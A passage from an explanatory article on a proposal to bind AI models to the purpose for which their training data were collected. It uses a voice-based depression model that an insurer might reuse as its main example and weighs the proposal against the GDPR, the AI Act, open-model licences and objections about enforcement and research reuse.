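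The gap is probably narrower for large language models than they suggest, because few of those models would pass the EDPB's strict test of anonymity. It is wider for models that only produce a score or a category, which are less likely to reveal anything about the people they were trained on. Employers and insurers would also find these models the easiest to use for sorting people.

### Detecting depression from a voice

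Their main example is a research group at a public hospital that trains a model to predict depression and anxiety disorders from voice recordings. Patients volunteer the recordings and their medical records to improve diagnosis and treatment, and the group properly anonymises both the data and the model.

An insurer could then buy the model and run it on calls to its telephone hotline, or obtain the anonymised recordings and train a model itself. The GDPR would not stop either transfer, although the patients had not agreed to them.

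The insurer would still process health data when it analysed an applicant's voice, so it would need her explicit consent or another exception under Article 9. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that applicants consent because they will not get a policy otherwise. Consent given under that pressure is arguably invalid, but an applicant can challenge it only if she knows what happened. If the insurer builds the hospital's model into a larger one, the larger model may output a premium without ever displaying a diagnosis.

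Companies already sell this kind of software. According to *AI models*, heise online's interview with both scholars, one company markets a tool to personnel departments for recognising depressed applicants by their voice. In slides published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Californian start-up Kintsugi described software that runs in the background of a patient's call with a clinician, "invisible to the patient", and detects signs of depression and anxiety from 20 seconds of speech. According to AI Directory (2026), Kintsugi announced in February 2026 that it was closing its commercial business because it could not get FDA clearance in time. The company also said it would put its research and technology into the public domain to help "the next generation of healers and innovators".

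Employers are as free as clinicians to use anything in the public domain. The release shows how easily such a model can be used outside the setting it was built for, though it does not show that anyone has misused the technology. According to TechYes' *Depression detecting ai kintsugi clinical ai startup shut down* (2026), Nicholas Cummins, who researches speech analysis at King's College London, expected companies to treat the model as a starting point and add their own data.

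People without depression also have reason to worry. In one published test, software of this kind flagged about 71% of people whose questionnaire answers suggested moderate to severe depression, and correctly cleared about 74% of the others. Suppose an employer uses it on 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom are depressed. It would flag about 71 of those 100 and about 240 of the other 900, so more than three quarters of the people it flagged would not be depressed.

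### A purpose that stays with the model

Under the proposal, a developer may train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. A separate rule for datasets requires anyone who trains on one to be able to prove why it was originally collected, and to keep the training and the model's use within that purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this duty "backward accountability". It would also apply to anonymised data, which the GDPR does not cover.

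The hospital would therefore declare before training that its model is for psychiatric diagnosis and treatment, and check that this purpose matches what it told the patients. An insurer that obtained the model could not use it to price policies, either directly or as a component of another model.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier leave open whether a later purpose has to be the same as the original one or only compatible with it. They reject the five factors in Article 6(4) GDPR as too vague and prefer lists of permitted and prohibited purposes. Their precedent is the European Health Data Space, an EU law on the reuse of health records. It permits purposes such as public health monitoring and prohibits using the records to refuse someone insurance or to advertise to them. Researchers need a permit, for which they have to show a justified purpose and adequate guarantees, and they work on the data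 in a secure environment. But Ruschemeier told heise online that it is unclear how authorities can control anonymised data after that, since passing it to a third party is not itself a prohibited use.

### What the rule is meant to achieve

The proposal has three objectives: accountability, supervision and limiting harm. Accountability means that every company in a chain of reuse is responsible for keeping to the purpose, even if it only bought the model. Supervision means that an authority can check models even when they contain no personal data. The authority would also gain an overview of which models exist, which no authority has now.

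The GDPR pursues similar aims in accountability and supervision, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to limit a different harm, mainly to people who are not in the training data. They argue that whoever holds the depression model has power over anyone whose voice can be recorded, even before using it. On this view, a law that applies only when someone runs the model on a person comes too late.

They also want to protect trust in research. The two scholars predict that volunteers may stop giving data to hospitals if they expect insurers to benefit, but offer no measurement of this. They cite a 2023 press report that UK Biobank, which holds health data that volunteers donated for medical research, had shared anonymised data with insurance companies. They think models from privileged or publicly funded research should be used only for such research. This would close a route left open by the EDPB's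 draft research guidelines, which let a company sell a study's results if they contain no personal data.

### A register and tiers of control

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would match the duties to the risk:

1. Anyone who trains or reuses a model checks that its purpose fits the purpose of the data, and assesses how others might use the model, including uses that the developer does not intend.
2. If the assessment reveals a possible high-risk use, the developer registers the model in a public database. Uses on the AI Act's high-risk list would count. So would the potential to affect very many people, for example through office software.
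3. A developer that wants to publish the weights of a registered model waits for the authority's decision. The authority can allow publication or require "hosted access", in which outsiders send queries to a model on the developer's servers and never receive the weights.

The hospital's model would have to go on the register, however small it is, because an employer could use it in hiring. Almost any language model can rank job applications, and hiring is on the AI Act's list, so the register would include nearly all of them, along with the many modified versions that developers publish. An authority could not examine each one carefully, so it would need a quick way to approve models that add little to what is already available.

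### The AI Act's intended purpose

The AI Act already has a similar-sounding concept, a system's intended purpose. It defines this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", judged from the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The intended purpose determines much of how the law treats the system. For instance, a tool intended for selecting job applicants is normally high-risk, so its provider must manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight.

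The Act does not forbid a change of purpose. A company that turns another firm's system into a hiring tool takes over the provider's duties and has to assess the tool again. Developers of high-risk systems must also consider the purpose for which any personal data were originally collected, but the new purpose does not have to match it. An insurer could in principle comply with the Act while using a model that patients had helped to build for their own treatment.

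Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also object that providers declare the purpose themselves and might choose a harmless one to avoid the stricter rules. The Act also does not treat selling a model as a risk in itself. It exempts models developed solely for research, so the hospital's project would mostly fall outside the Act until someone used the model for something else.

The Act is stricter about job interviews than this comparison suggests. It bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical and safety uses. The ban may well cover a tool that detects depression in an applicant's voice, though a company could argue that depression is an illness, not an emotion. The ban does not apply to insurers, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

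The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. According to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, legislators added it because the risks of such models depend on context, so no single risk category fits them. The chapter requires documentation from most developers and adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training computation. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier doubt that a computation threshold can replace a judgment about social harm, and a voice model for depression would fall far below this one.

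### Licences that forbid certain uses

Some developers of open models already restrict what people may do with them. BLOOM, a multilingual language model, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were both released in 2022 under licences that prohibit uses such as giving medical advice and discriminating against people because of predicted personal characteristics. Anyone who passes on either model, or a modified version of it, has to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids inferring health information about people without the rights and consents that the law requires.

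Unlike the AI Act, these licences set limits that are supposed to keep applying when the model is passed on. An insurer would breach such a licence if it used the model to reject people with predicted depression. The licences are also easy to write, and Kintsugi could have ruled out hiring and insurance in a few sentences.

When a licence limits what a model may be used for, the developer decides what to forbid, whatever the people in the training data agreed to, and can drop a restriction in the next version. Enforcement also depends on the developer. An applicant rejected with the model's help is not a party to the licence and usually cannot sue under it, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. A company that is closing down will not monitor how its users apply the model. Mühlhoff told heise online that open datasets should also have licences with purpose limits.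 Those licences would help most if a public authority could enforce them, which would in effect make the limits law.

### Whether a general-purpose model can have a purpose

The hospital can say what its model is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose because it can be the building block of hundreds of single-purpose systems (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023, *The value chain of general-purpose AI*).

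In their German paper, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that general-purpose models with systemic risk should be bound to a purpose too, which they say rules out models with open-ended purposes. A democratic process would instead list the permitted purposes, users and settings. Taken literally, this would make today's leading chatbots unlawful in their present form. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* takes a more lenient position that is hard to reconcile with this one. It would put powerful models on the register and let an authority decide about publication.

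Legislators could write a longer list of permitted purposes, but a list that covered tax letters, homework, recipes and computer code would exclude very little. Listing forbidden purposes would be more practical, but the rule would then work much like the AI Act's bans and no longer depend on why anyone collected the training data. The proposal therefore adds most for narrow models, where a purpose can be stated precisely and a departure from it is easy to recognise.

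### Who would police open weights

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that their rule would not prevent anyone from publishing a model. The developer would publish the purpose with the weights, and anyone who downloaded them would have to respect it. They expect the rule to make open release easier to defend, because it would address the risk of uncontrolled reuse.

It is hard to find out who has broken the rule. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves argue that a company can hide a borrowed model inside its own and that the people affected can hardly prove it. They suggest that the EU's AI Office could supervise the system. But for models that are not general-purpose, the office only advises national regulators and cannot revise their decisions, according to the policy site EuroProspects. Unless legislators gave the office more powers, each country's authority would be responsible for the voice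 model. A developer outside Europe might never register, and the EU's experience with Clearview suggests that fines would not make it comply.

Authorities would do better to start with the companies that use models on people in Europe. An insurer, for example, can lose its licence, and inspectors can visit its offices. If it had to document which models it had built on and their purposes, inspectors would not need to work out from its premiums whether it had used the hospital's model. This applies backward accountability to the final user, and it is probably the easiest part of the proposal to enforce.

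Hosted access would prevent the problem at the source, but it has drawbacks. Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, argued during the negotiations on the AI Act that placing the full burden on open-source publishers would encourage them to shield models from scrutiny, which could stifle safety research and later innovation. It wanted the responsibility to be shared along the supply chain. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that independent researchers could still examine a hosted model. That is true of research that needs only queries, but some safety research requires the weights. Hosting also costs money, and Kintsugi, which was closing, would have struggled to host its model for anyone.

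### Whether the rule governs training data

In the German paper, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say they want to regulate the finished model, not the collection of training data. But requiring the model's purpose to match the purpose for which the data was collected inevitably limits what a developer may train on.

Under this rule, a model trained on the sister's post would have to serve the purposes for which the network collected it, hosting it and selling advertising, or compatible ones. A company that scraped the page would have to find out why the network held the post, and could no longer treat scraping as a new collection with its own purpose. That would close the gap in the GDPR's compatibility test. But the company would also have to trace the purposes of billions of other pages, and no model could be compatible with all of them, so applying the rule strictly would end training on the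 open web.

Ruschemeier might accept that result. She told heise online that the largest technology companies should train only on data whose origin they can prove, but she was not particularly hopeful. She also conceded that datasets are much harder to regulate than models, because data can be anywhere, whereas models need infrastructure that only some companies have. A state also cannot restrict anonymised data, she said, without showing what harm the data causes. Her point about infrastructure is right for the largest models but much less convincing for a voice model, which a small start-up can train.

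Matching purposes also does little for the applicant. Suppose the insurer pays volunteers to record their voices and tells them it will use the recordings to price policies. The purposes match and the insurer has been honest with the volunteers, but the applicant on the hotline is no better off. Only a decision that pricing insurance by voice is illegitimate would protect her. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want a democratically accountable body to make such decisions, but they leave the list of acceptable purposes to later work. Without that list, the rule protects the patients who gave the data better than the people the model is used on, even though harm to those people motivates the proposal.

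### Whether it would stop useful reuse

The philosopher of law Mireille Hildebrandt has argued that large datasets are valuable because they reveal patterns nobody predicted, so fixing the purpose in advance is presumptuous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that "basic research" could count as a valid purpose. Researchers could then explore freely and would need a new review only to apply the resulting model elsewhere.

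Suppose the hospital discovers that its model also picks up early signs of Parkinson's disease. It could study this as research, but neurologists elsewhere could not use the model until a reviewer agreed. Few of the patients who gave recordings would object, and a delay could harm people whose illness goes unnoticed. One sentence in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* goes further and would keep models made from research data "within the purpose of research". Read literally, this would stop the hospital from using its own model to treat patients, which was the reason for building it.

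Legislators could avoid both results by presuming that reuse within healthcare is acceptable and requiring a review only for uses outside it. This resembles contextual integrity, which the legal scholar Isabel Hahn has recommended for enforcing purpose limitation against companies that hold a lot of data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that her approach concerns the people in the training data, and an anonymous model contains none of their data. But job interviews and insurance calls have their own norms. A job applicant expects the interviewer to judge her answers, not to learn from her voice that she may be ill, and that norm applies whether or not the model contains anyone's data.
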